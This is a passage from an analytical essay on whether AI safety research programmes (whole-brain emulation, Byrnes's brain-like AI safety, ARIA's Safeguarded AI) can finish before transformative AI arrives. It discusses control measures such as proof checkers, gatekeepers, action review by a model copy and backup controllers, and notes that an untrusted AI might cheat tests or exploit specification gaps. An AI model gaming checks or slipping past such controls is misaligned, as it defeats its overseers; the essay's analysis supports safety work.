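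The product is 10% × 10% × 0.3% × 1,000, or 0.03 basis points. That is a three-in-a-million reduction in risk for $100 million, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. This rate falls as spending grows, and djbinder estimates it at 1.5 basis points per billion for $10 million and 0.05 for $1 billion.

### How much the inputs matter

The cut from 0.9 to 0.3 percent seems slightly too large. The formula gives more than 0.3 percent for any moratorium that lasts between about four months and seven years on average. But correcting this can at most triple the estimate.

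The number of months saved is more open to dispute. djbinder argues that AI will soon redo most of what neuroscientists can do now, and that nobody will know which measurements to take until near-AGI systems can help. But the memo also says that the slow part after AGI is growing and testing neurons, which would take a superintelligence just as long. Completing one useful batch of these experiments beforehand would therefore save one to three months rather than a third of a month.

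| Change to the estimate | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| Moratorium of the ideal length | 0.9 |
| 30% chance that emulations are useful | 0.9 |
| 30% chance of a moratorium | 0.9 |
| One month saved instead of 0.3 | 1 |
| All four changes | About 28 |

Each change is small enough that reasonable people could disagree about it, but together they raise the estimate almost a hundredfold. Equally small changes in the other direction would lower it just as much. Few funders would trust such an estimate to rank emulation against other projects, but it shows that the case for emulation depends on several favourable guesses at once.

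The estimate also leaves out the possibility that emulation arrives first. djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and sees essentially no overlap with the dates for emulation. Ord's broad forecast does overlap with them. With a median of 2048, bringing emulation forward by a year raises its chance of being in time by about 1.4 percentage points, so a month adds about 0.12 points.

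If $100 million would save that month, and we keep djbinder's assumptions of a 10 percent chance of usefulness and 1,000 basis points of risk removed, the benefit is about 1.2 basis points per billion dollars. That is four times the memo's total, without any moratorium. Greenblatt's shorter timelines give about 0.9. A median of 2068 roughly halves the first figure and cuts the second to about 0.3. We still have to multiply all these figures by the chance that emulation ever works, and $100 million may not save a whole month when the full programme costs tens of billions. Even so, the worlds that the memo dismisses could easily add as much benefit as those it includes.

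### Could the research do harm?

Emulation research could also make transformative AI arrive sooner. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers would have to build many partial emulations before a complete one, and that AI developers would adopt any that proved powerful. AI would then become more capable sooner, long before researchers had faithfully emulated anyone.

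An appendix to the memo estimates this effect, assuming that neuroscience contributes about 3 percent of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7 percent of a year's spending on the relevant kind of neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21 percent of a year, or about 18 hours, which djbinder calls negligible.

Speeding up AI by 18 hours may not be negligible next to a benefit of three in a million. McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point. At that rate, losing 18 hours of research would raise the risk by about 20 in a million, seven times the reduction expected from the same $100 million. Neither guess is solid, and djbinder thinks neuroscience will most likely contribute nothing to AI progress. But if the benefit is as small as the memo estimates, even a slight acceleration of AI could outweigh it.

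### Why fund it anyway?

Much of the benefit of whole-brain emulation would remain even if it arrived after transformative AI. Better models of the brain could help scientists test treatments for Alzheimer's disease or addiction before trying them on patients, and that would still be useful in 2060. Schons first took up emulation to reduce the risks of advanced AI. He is now less sure it will help, given how fast AI is moving, and thinks other benefits could be larger. For a funder who cares about medicine and neuroscience, any safety benefit would be a bonus.

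A funder interested only in AI risk could still pay for the first stage without committing to the rest. A fly or zebrafish emulation would cost at most about a hundredth as much as a human one and could be ready by the early 2030s. It would show which biological details a faithful copy needs, the largest unknown in every estimate above. If it worked and transformative AI was still some way off, the funder could go on to the mouse. If it failed, the funder would have avoided spending billions on a human brain scan that lacked the necessary data.

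Small amounts of funding also go further in brain emulation because fewer than 500 people work on it directly. djbinder, who is sceptical of the idea, thinks $10 million could be a reasonable investment. But specialists take time to train, and djbinder expects almost no useful result from new funding if AGI is less than five years away. In *Whole brain emulation*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours suggests the even cheaper step of paying somebody to work out whether the field deserves support. It knew of nobody doing this full time.

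The choice of project may matter more than the total budget. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mostly agreed with the essay and would distrust an unspecified plan to work on emulation, but counted certain projects to map the brain's wiring among the most promising work in AI safety. Mapping the circuits behind human motives would take far less time than emulating a whole brain, and it could help people trying to make brain-like AI safe.

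## Does research on brain-like AI face the same deadline?

Steven Byrnes studies the circuits behind human motives to help make brain-like AI safe, though he isn't looking forward to its arrival. He compares his work to earthquake safety, which people study because earthquakes will come whether anyone wants them or not.

Byrnes's deadline is the arrival of brain-like AI. Large language models could transform the world before anyone understands the brain's learning algorithm, or they could stall and someone could then discover that algorithm. A forecast of transformative AI in general combines these possibilities, so a funder can't apply it to Byrnes's work without first separating them.

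### What Byrnes is trying to find

Byrnes thinks that more than 90 percent of the human brain, including the cortex, starts life with no useful knowledge and learns from experience. The main exceptions are the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which contain instincts and supply rewards that mark pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. In his view, even a desire for friendship or justice ultimately comes from these rewards. Many evolutionary psychologists would disagree, because they think the cortex contains specialised abilities from birth. Byrnes lists checking his neuroscience as an open problem, and says that if it is wrong, people should also discard the safety work he built on it.

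Programmers who built a brain-like AI would have to write its rewards themselves. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, became superhuman at chess because its programmers rewarded it for winning, and it would have become extremely good at losing if they had rewarded that instead. Byrnes expects developers of brain-like AI to try obvious reward functions, switch the AI off when it misbehaves, and try again. This works while the AI is weak, but he thinks it will eventually fail catastrophically. Developers who notice the danger in time may search the literature for a reward function that works. Byrnes wants them to find one, so his research will be mature when the literature contains it.

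Byrnes has two rough plans. One is to give the AI desires that people approve of and hope that they survive as it keeps learning. But learning changes what the AI's concepts mean. An AI that wants to be helpful might have to decide whether helping a believer includes talking them out of a false religion, and its training examples may not settle the question. The other plan is to copy human social instincts into the reward function, since those instincts have produced at least some wise and kind people. Byrnes worries that these instincts work only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among people of roughly equal power.

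At the end of 2025 he thought both plans had severe problems that might have no solution. He had made quick progress the year before, when he sketched how the brain might produce compassion and the wish to follow norms. Applying this to AI was much slower, partly because brain-like AI doesn't exist yet, so it can't be studied through experiments as the brain can. His 2025 results were mostly foundations, such as a vocabulary for describing reward functions and a more detailed account of the circuit that he thinks produces both compassion and spite.

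For 2026 he planned to work out what an AI with something like human social instincts would do, and whether the desires in his other plan would last. His overall goal was to solve the problem, prove it unsolvable, or at least get closer to one of the two. A solution would include an outline of the code for the reward function and a description of the training environment.

Few people work on making brain-like AI safe. Byrnes cites a tally that puts worldwide spending on AGI safety at about $150 million a year, and thinks well under 1 percent of it goes to technical work unrelated to language models.

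### If language models stall

The value of this research depends on which kind of AI turns out to be dangerous:

expected value = chance that brain-like AI is the dangerous kind × chance that the work matures before it × chance of success × payoff

The last two factors are the same as in the basic formula. The others depend on what happens to language models. In the simplest case, language models never become transformative AI. Brain-like AI would then be the main danger, and the safety work would have to be ready before it arrives.

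In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could take more or less time. The geometric mean of that range is about 11 years, which is the median arrival time if such AI has a 6 percent chance of arriving each year. If the safety work has a 5 percent chance of maturing each year, it would be ready first about 45 percent of the time. These are the same rates as in the earlier example of the race formula.

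*AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) rejected the common assumption that a stall in language models would mean decades of safety. Byrnes argued that the field of AI had changed beyond recognition within 10 or 20 years, which was enough time for somebody to invent a new technique, refine it and scale it up. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was a backwater until 2012.

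The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, put numbers on a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last breakthrough came A years ago, the chance that the next one is still more than t years away is

A / (A + t)

The transformer, the design behind large language models, is nine years old. The formula gives a 25 percent chance that an equally important invention arrives within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. For an invention as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the same chances correspond to about 5 and 16 years.

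Alexander meant this as a warning that a new kind of AI could come soon. The same formula also gives a 25 percent chance that the next breakthrough like the transformer takes more than 27 years, so slow research has a better chance of finishing in time. Safety work with a 5 percent chance of maturing each year would be ready before the new AI 44 percent of the time if that AI required a breakthrough like the transformer, and 55 percent of the time if it required one like deep learning.

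Others expect a longer wait. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* (Byrnes, 2025) saw no compelling reason to expect a much better approach within 5 or 10 years if language models failed, since neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's algorithm without finding it. Another replied that computing power has only just become cheap enough. A training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 at the time, and the price should fall to about $30,000 within five years. Even so, this reader thought such reasons alone justified no more than about a 25 percent chance of a much better approach within ten years. That is about 3 percent a year, which would raise the safety work's chance of being in time to 63 percent.

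These estimates may make the safety work look more promising than it is, because a stall in language model progress could speed up the search for alternatives. Alexander expects AI companies to ignore new approaches while language models keep improving, then try every proposal they have once progress stops. The companies already own the computing power to scale up whatever works.

### How much warning would there be?

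Byrnes thinks brain-like AI could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and perhaps within a single training run. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like AI would have to reach human understanding mostly by itself, so in his view most of the difficulty comes before it impresses anyone. Similarly, getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player was hard, but going far beyond that took little extra work.

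He guesses that the last stretch would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas he says *AI 2027* implies millions. The safety work should therefore be ready about two years before superintelligence, which lowers the chance that it arrives in time from 45 to 40 percent on his timelines.

The short warning matters more to a funder who plans to wait until brain-like AI looks promising before paying for the safety research. If two years remained and the research had a 5 percent chance of maturing each year, it would have only about a 10 percent chance of being ready in time.

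Many readers doubt that the change would be so sudden. Several objected that the brain is too complicated for anyone to find its algorithm all at once. If they are right, a funder could wait longer, and researchers could study early versions of the AI before they had to make a powerful one safe.

### If language models can get there

Now suppose that language models have a 14 percent chance each year of reaching transformative AI. Their median arrival is then about five years away, close to Greenblatt's forecast. Brain-like AI still has a 6 percent chance each year, and whichever arrives first is the dangerous kind. Brain-like AI will arrive first 6 times out of 20, or 30 percent of the time.

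A funder might multiply this 30 percent by the earlier 45 percent and get 14 percent. That would be too high, because brain-like AI can come first only if it beats language models, which usually means that it comes early. The correct calculation includes both kinds of AI in the deadline:

chance of being in time for brain-like AI = b / (b + l) × a / (a + b + l)

Here a is the yearly rate at which the safety work matures, b is the rate for brain-like AI, and l is the rate for language models. The result is 30 percent of 5/25, or 6 percent.

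Most people are unsure whether language models will stall. They can average the two cases, weighting each by how likely they think it is.

| Chance that language models stall | Chance that the work is in time for brain-like AI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 90% | 42% |
| 100% | 45% |

The answer depends far more on whether language models become dangerous first than on exactly when brain-like AI arrives. A funder could easily count that possibility twice by multiplying the 18 percent that Greenblatt's forecast gave the 15-year programme by the chance that brain-like AI is the dangerous kind. The forecast's timeline is short mainly because language models are improving quickly, and the multiplication already excludes the cases in which they become dangerous first.

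The 6 percent figure is based on the assumption that the safety work is useless if language models arrive first. In another 14 percent of cases, language models arrive first but the work is ready by then, and it could still help in some of these. For instance, language models might invent brain-like AI. Byrnes doubts this because he thinks they will remain research tools like search engines, but he says it would make little difference to the alignment problem if they did invent it. If language models always invented brain-like AI soon after they succeeded, and nothing had gone fatally wrong by then, the work would be in time in 20 percent of cases instead of 6.

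### An agenda for the other route

Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes who spent 23 years in a laboratory that modelled brain functions, estimates a 50 to 90 percent chance that the first AI able to take over the world will be a language model with added human-like abilities. He thinks the most important additions are lasting memory, the ability to notice its own uncertainty and mistakes, and the ability to plan and manage its thoughts.

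Herd tries to predict such systems in enough detail to see how their alignment might fail, then looks for remedies that developers could apply even in a hurry. One remedy is for a separate copy of the model to review each action before the system takes it. He notes that AI coding tools already include a simple version of this review.

A project like this is much less likely than Byrnes's to arrive too late. If language models are advancing quickly, a project that takes two years will be ready before either kind of AI about 67 percent of the time. Language models win the race 70 percent of the time in that scenario, so the project is in time for the right kind of AI in about 47 percent of cases. If language models stall, the project is worth nothing on the same strict assumptions. If the payoffs and chances of success are equal, Byrnes's work would be the better choice only for someone who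 thought a stall was at least 47 percent likely.

Byrnes's best counterargument is that research on brain-like AI is neglected. He thinks researchers should prepare for every plausible kind of AI, and that far fewer people work on his scenario than on the language-model one. Another grant may achieve more in a field with under $1.5 million a year than in a crowded one, which could outweigh a lower chance that the research is needed.

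The two agendas also overlap. A language model that kept learning after release might reinterpret its goals, which is similar to Byrnes's worry about whether good desires would last. Herd thinks much of Byrnes's analysis also applies to language models that learn continually and get more training by trial and error. If a quarter of the value carried over, the 6 percent in the racing case would rise to between 9 and 10 percent.

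Predicting the form of future AI is hard even over short periods. In 2023 Herd expected developers to make language models more capable by surrounding them with tools for memory and planning. He now says he was largely wrong about the speed and order of events, because early systems such as AutoGPT didn't quickly become useful. But Herd could correct his predictions within three years, while Byrnes may have to wait decades to learn whether his were right.

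### Does progress in 2026 count against Byrnes?

The rapid progress of 2026 makes it more likely that language models will not need to be replaced. The mathematical problems that OpenAI's models have solved are especially hard to reconcile with Byrnes's claim in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models get their power almost entirely from imitating human text and that existing human knowledge is their natural ceiling, because a new proof goes beyond that knowledge.

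In June 2026 Byrnes added a reply to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He stood by his view but regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess programs get better every year and still aren't going to take over the world. He now says that language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others that transformative AI needs. His usual example is founding a company and growing it over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

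A critic asked Byrnes that month whether he had allowed for language models that also learn by trial and error on huge numbers of varied tasks. He answered that he already counted such training as part of language-model progress and still didn't expect it to be enough. He has never published his full argument and doesn't plan to. He fears that if he is right about what language models lack, explaining it could help somebody build dangerous AI sooner.

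His reply makes the view harder to test, since better scores no longer count against it. The mathematical results are weaker evidence against it than they look, because trial-and-error training works best when answers are clearly right or wrong, as proofs are. An AI that ran a company or a research programme for a year without help would be much stronger evidence. The limits that METR still saw in AI's research ability at Anthropic fit Byrnes's view, but they also fit steady improvement that hasn't yet removed them.

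Suppose a funder thinks the progress of 2026 was three times as likely if language models are going to succeed as if they are going to stall. A funder who previously thought a stall was 50 percent likely should now think it is 25 percent likely, and the chance that Byrnes's work is in time for brain-like AI drops from 26 to 16 percent. A funder who was 90 percent sure of a stall should still be 75 percent sure, and the chance that the work is in time drops only from 42 to 36 percent.

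## How did faster AI progress change the formal-methods programmes?

Faster progress in language models makes Byrnes's research less likely to be needed, but the effect on formal methods is more mixed, because AI can now do part of the work. In 2024 ARIA, the UK research agency, started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop mathematical guarantees for AI systems. ARIA has since cancelled an £18 million award and turned much of the programme towards cybersecurity, mainly because AI improved faster than its planners expected.

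### What a guarantee needs

Suppose a company wants an AI system to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid, and wants proof that the system is safe. It first needs a world model, which here means equations for how power stations, cables and customers respond to what the AI does. It then needs a specification. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, gives an example that amounts to

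P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, but not if it does nothing) < 1/10,000

The comparison with doing nothing means that the AI doesn't have to prevent accidents that would have happened anyway.

Finally, the company needs a certificate that the system meets the specification. One kind, a barrier certificate, assigns a number to every possible state of the grid. The grid can't reach a dangerous state if it starts at a negative number, every dangerous state has a positive number, and nothing the AI does can push the number past zero. Finding such a function may take an enormous search, but checking one is much easier.

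Engineers can let an untrusted AI system search for proofs because a small program called a proof checker tests each one. They need to trust only the checker, which is simple enough for people to verify. If the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat, the checker rejects the proof.

For systems too complicated to prove safe in advance, Dalrymple describes a verifier that checks, before every action, whether a simple backup controller could still return the system to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup controller takes over.

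The certificate covers only what is in the model, so if the equations leave out storms that bring down two power lines at once, the proof does not apply to those storms. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models, which meant writing them in a language that both people and proof checkers could read.

For ordinary software, the proof has usually been the slowest part of verification. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), puts the work on the seL4 kernel at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, somewhat more than the 2009 figures. At that rate, about 340 lines per person-year, a program of a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and ARIA notes that larger systems have tended to need disproportionately more proof effort.

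Building a model of a physical system can also take a long time. One team in the programme, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before choosing where to apply the method.

### The 2024 plan

Dalrymple wanted researchers to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would let another AI system act only within agreed limits. A later planning document, ARIA's *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025), describes a secure facility that would contain the most capable AI. Only the narrower applications that AI produced, each with a guarantee for its own setting, would leave the facility.

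Dalrymple designed each of the programme's three technical areas to answer an objection. The first, scaffolding, would answer people who thought nobody could formally specify what safety means in the real world. The machine-learning area would answer those who thought AI with guarantees could never compete with ordinary AI, and the applications area would answer those who thought nobody would use it.

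ARIA spread the money over several calls. For the scaffolding, it offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory (Innovate UK Business Connect, *Safeguarded AI*, 2024) and another £14.2 million for software and user interfaces (Innovate UK Business Connect, *Safeguarded AI*, 2025). It planned two rounds of applications (ARIA, 2024), and nine teams were working on the first by April 2025 (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

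| Part of the programme | Purpose | Planned funding | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: theory | A mathematical language for models, specifications and certificates | Up to £3.5m in the first year | Continued |
| Scaffolding: software and interfaces | Tools for writing and checking them | £14.2m | Continued, with a wider purpose |
| Machine learning | AI that helps build models, finds proofs and controls systems | £1m, then £18m | ARIA cancelled the £18m award in 2025 |
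| Applications | Trials in areas such as energy and medicine | £5.4m, then £8.4m | ARIA replaced the second round with cybersecurity |

Dalrymple didn't expect the programme to complete the work by itself. He hoped a convincing demonstration would persuade governments and companies to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees while researchers finished the work. He modelled this as a game whose result depends on the length of the wait and how much money people could make in the meantime.

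In the game, no party wants the agreement if the research needs more than about 25 years. If it needs between 14 and 25 years, everyone would be better off with an agreement, but each party would be tempted to break it. If it needs less than about 14 years, keeping the agreement is rational for each party that expects the others to keep it.

In an updated version of the thesis, Dalrymple (2024) guessed that people thought the research would take 30 years and that AI with guarantees would earn 3 percent of what unconstrained AI could. He thought a successful programme would shift these estimates to 13 years and 6 percent, which would be enough for an agreement. He guessed that the true figures were 10 years and 20 percent.

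Cutting the research from 30 years to 13 would raise the chance that it finishes in time from 27 to about 48 percent on Ord's forecast, and from 7 to 21 percent on Greenblatt's. These figures assume a fixed deadline, but Dalrymple was trying to delay it. If the parties held back unconstrained AI until the research was ready, a 13-year programme could finish in time even if AI companies could have built dangerous systems in five years.

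### Why ARIA cancelled the £18 million award

In April 2025 ARIA's call for applications for the machine-learning work, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. One non-profit organisation would then receive £18 million and work until the end of 2027. The organisation would need very strong security because ARIA thought the resulting AI could do serious harm in the wrong hands.

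ARIA already expected general AI progress to matter. In its funding call, it asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over two years, including how much of the improvement would come from better AI in general. It also warned that it might fund nobody.

Applications for the £18 million were due by 1 October 2025. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues shortly before the deadline that he would more likely than not reject every application. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA published the explanation on 28 November.

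Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded his expectations. He was responding to a trend across four or five models. He now expected that many of the abilities the £18 million would have paid for would arrive soon anyway.

An award like this can come too late even if transformative AI is decades away. The new organisation would have started around the end of 2025 and spent two years adapting existing AI models, while commercial developers released better ones every few months. Its work had to be useful before general models could do the same thing without that work, which would happen much earlier than the arrival of transformative AI.

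The argument is stronger for some of the work than for the rest. The organisation was supposed to train AI to help experts build world models, to reason consistently about them, to check plans against specifications, and to control systems safely. General AI has since become much better at proof, which helps most with checking plans. There is less evidence that it can build a model of a power grid that an engineer would approve.

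### A toolkit and a firewall

ARIA moved the £18 million into the scaffolding, now called tooling, roughly doubling what it had offered in its first calls for theory and software. Dalrymple wanted the toolkit to cover software, hardware, groups of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge. It had been meant mainly to certify AI that controls physical systems.

His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the connections used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These connections once ran over dedicated wires but now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. He chose information technology partly because engineers there find out quickly whether something works, and he thought the programme had to make a difference sooner.

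ARIA changed the applications a few months later. It had planned to show that companies could offer powerful AI through controlled applications with guarantees instead of an open chat interface. The plan made sense if companies might keep the riskiest AI off the open market, but according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had proved that hypothesis false. ARIA cancelled the second round for physical systems and put cybersecurity first, but let existing projects finish.

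Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it since before it began, took over as director. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the programme changed direction because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She concentrates instead on making society more resilient.

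The first cybersecurity call, worth £20 million, followed the same month, and ARIA later chose eight projects worth £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. Teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify something for six weeks, an independent "red team" attacks it for one, and the teams spend the last week studying the results and choosing the next target.

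ARIA's main reason for urgency is that AI also helps attackers. The call reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a flaw in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

The programme still ends in 2027, but it has a different goal. A verified firewall could be useful within a couple of years, so it is much more likely than the gatekeeper to arrive in time. It would also do much less, because it could make it harder for a misaligned AI to break into a power station but wouldn't make that AI pursue what its developers intended. In terms of the basic formula, ARIA accepted a smaller payoff for a better chance of succeeding and of being in time. Anyone adding Safeguarded AI to a reference class should record that ARIA dropped the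 2024 goal, and shouldn't count the programme as a success even if the firewall is ready on schedule.

The toolkit could also speed up AI progress. ARIA will publish it as open source, and Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use it to train their models in formal reasoning. He argues that a proof checker gives better feedback than ordinary tests, because a model can pass tests by cheating, but a proof has to cover every case. Companies that train better models this way might bring the deadline forward a little, but nobody at ARIA has published an estimate of how much.

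### Faster proof against a closer deadline

Faster AI progress brings the deadline closer but also shortens the research. The two effects cancel out if both times shrink by the same factor. But proof is only part of the work, so the research may speed up by less than AI progress does.

The 15-year programme had a 44 percent chance of being in time when the median time to the deadline was Ord's 12 years. Suppose AI progress cuts that median to 6 years and makes proof ten times faster, but doesn't speed up the work on models and specifications. The programme's new chance then depends on how much of its 15 years would have gone into proof.

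| Share of the 15 years spent on proof | New duration | New chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 years | 27% |
| 20% | 12.3 years | 32% |
| 50% | 8.3 years | 42% |
| 80% | 4.2 years | 59% |

Faster AI progress makes the programme more likely to finish in time only if proof would otherwise have taken more than about 56 percent of its time. Even if AI could find every proof instantly, the threshold would fall only to 50 percent. The same thresholds apply to Greenblatt's forecast if its median is also halved, because the change depends only on how much the two times shrink relative to each other. The table assumes that the stages follow one another and that the dates are independent.

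A verified firewall is probably above the threshold, because its behaviour is fairly easy to describe and the proof is long, while a guarantee for an AI agent that deals with people all day is probably below it. So the same AI progress could make the firewall more likely to arrive in time and the guarantee less likely to.

### How much faster has proof become?

Writing machine-checked proofs was once so laborious that only specialists did it. In 2024 AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies each step.

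A 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested whether general-purpose language models could do the same for software. The models received 12,504 formal specifications and had to write programs and proofs that the programs met the specifications. According to ARIA's call, the models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (which verifies code in the programming language Rust) and 27 percent in Lean. The languages probably account for part of the gap, since Dafny fills in many proof steps automatically and Lean leaves more of them to the author.

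AI is starting to be used to verify real software too. Early in 2026 a team at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. Ammann reports in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that they also proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. The AI had no special training in proving theorems.

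None of this shows that AI makes proof ten times faster. The benchmark measures how often models succeed, its tasks are much smaller than an operating system, and nobody has timed people and AI on the same large system. But if AI could produce a proof like seL4's in months, proof would no longer be the slowest part of verifying software.

### The case that specifications set the pace

The benchmark gives the models a finished specification, which real projects don't start with. Sceptics think most of the difficulty lies in writing a specification and a model of the world.

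The zlib proof shows how even a simple specification can leave something out. A program that did nothing would also return every file unchanged, satisfying that property without compressing anything. Programmers would notice this immediately, but they could easily miss a similar gap in a rule about harm to people, especially if a capable AI were searching for ways around it.

Andrew Dickson argued more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (LessWrong, 2024) that a proof is about symbols, so it can guarantee something about the physical world only as far as the underlying model matches that world. He said the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve bodies and societies that nobody can model in enough detail. He also doubted that AI would improve the models much before it became dangerous itself.

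Progress since then has resolved only part of this problem. AI has already sped up proof, well before transformative AI, but there is no comparable evidence that it has sped up modelling bodies or societies. ARIA had partly avoided the problem from the start, because in 2024 Dalrymple wanted applications that scientists already understood in principle and could predict, which left out many of the hardest cases.

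Cybersecurity avoids more of this problem. ARIA argues in its call that attacks on the code itself all arrive as data through a wire, so engineers can in principle describe everything an attacker could do. But it concedes that engineers often lack the descriptions they would need. Chip makers usually document their processors' behaviour in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and two manufacturers can read the same passage differently.

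Proofs about code can't stop every attack. ARIA estimates that only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks on code alone. The rest involves methods such as tricking an employee or tampering with a supplier, which a verified firewall might not stop.

Ammann accepts much of the sceptics' case. She wrote in her letter that getting specifications right for real systems, and doing it at scale, "remains genuinely hard". In the revised thesis she expects proofs to become easy to produce, so people will need to examine specifications and assumptions most carefully. Part of the toolkit is meant to help with this by having AI interview the people affected, draft a specification, and then look for unusual cases and hidden assumptions that they should consider.

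If this works, AI will speed up specifications too, and fewer programmes will fall below the 56 percent threshold. But that speed-up would be harder to rely on than the one for proofs, because a checker can reject a bad proof from an untrustworthy AI, while no program can check whether a specification matches what people meant. Either the AI that drafts the specification has to be reasonably trustworthy, or people have to review its work at human speed. Ammann lists as an open question whether researchers should assume that leading AI models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

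The red team's reports should provide some evidence about who is right. The checker has already confirmed each proof, so a successful attack on a verified program must exploit a gap in the specification, a false assumption, or a fault in the checker. Teams that started in September 2026 have time for about eight cycles before the projects end in November 2027. If they verify much larger systems each time and the red team finds few gaps, specifications for software are probably not the obstacle that sceptics expect. Success would still provide little evidence about Dickson's examples, because none of these projects needs a model of a human body.

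## Can faster research or slower AI development buy enough time?

ARIA responded to a closer deadline by choosing a smaller goal. A programme that keeps its original goal can still improve its odds if its researchers finish sooner or if governments and companies postpone the deadline. By the marginal-year formula, a year gained either way adds about 2 percentage points to the 15-year programme's chance of finishing in time.

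Money that speeds up one research programme helps only that programme, while slowing AI development helps every unfinished one. Slowing AI would also do more harm, since patients would have to wait longer for any cures that AI might find.

### Work that extra people can't shorten

Extra money usually pays for more people, who may not speed up the work. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, argued that alignment research lacks serial time more than anything else. Serial time is calendar time that more people and money can't reduce, because the steps must be done one after another.

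Suppose, he wrote, that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer makes success impossible, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the work that can be split.

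Soares was answering researchers who make AI more capable and justify it by saying their work advances alignment even more. In his view, they mostly advance alignment work that a larger team could finish later, and in doing so use up time needed for research that has to be done in sequence.

Soares thinks researchers can easily share the work of observing how existing AI systems behave, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds has to happen much more in sequence. A field may have to train a generation in a half-right theory before someone young enough to see past it finds a better one, and he doubts this could happen three times in five years, no matter how many people work on it.

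If doubling the staff halved the 15-year programme to 7.5 years, its chance of finishing in time would rise from 18 to 36 percent on Greenblatt's forecast. But if the extra people could shorten only five of the 15 years, doubling the staff would cut the programme to 12.5 years and raise its chance to 22 percent. Even with unlimited staff, ten years of serial work would remain, and the chance would be 27 percent.

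Extra people can also help by trying different approaches. Suppose four teams each pursue their own idea, with a median time to success of 15 years and a log-spread of 0.6, and their completion times are independent. The median time until the first success would be about eight years. This assumes that all four ideas would eventually work, which is optimistic for long shots. But the result suggests that a funder with more money for serial work should usually start another line of research instead of enlarging the first.

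A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update also argued that somebody could solve alignment within ten years, and that the slow progress so far is weak evidence that nobody will. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever come up with an original approach to alignment, and that many of them had similar backgrounds. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of absolute rest, until Einstein quickly solved the problem.

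Better tools can also turn serial work into parallel work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of improving a robot factory, which takes several rounds of finding, making and testing changes. An accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes at once. Without one, the rounds would still take time, however many engineers worked on them. The same limit applies to the many AI agents that companies can now use for research. The agents can try more ideas at once and think through each one faster, but they still have to wait for slow steps such as growing neurons.

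Some readers of Soares's note rejected his premise that success requires a full theory. One argued that rough practical methods might be enough to align AI at about the human level, which could then help align the next generation. The methods would only have to stay ahead of the AI at each step. Another pointed out that engineering is much easier than mathematics to divide among many people, and that wartime engineers have made very rapid progress. The reply was that alignment isn't yet engineering, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle.

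### Why MIRI turned to policy

MIRI had worked on the theory of alignment for most of its history. At the end of 2020, Soares wrote that a research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024, MIRI said it thought the field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It would continue some research but would probably prioritize policy and communications. It now sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood the problem far better.

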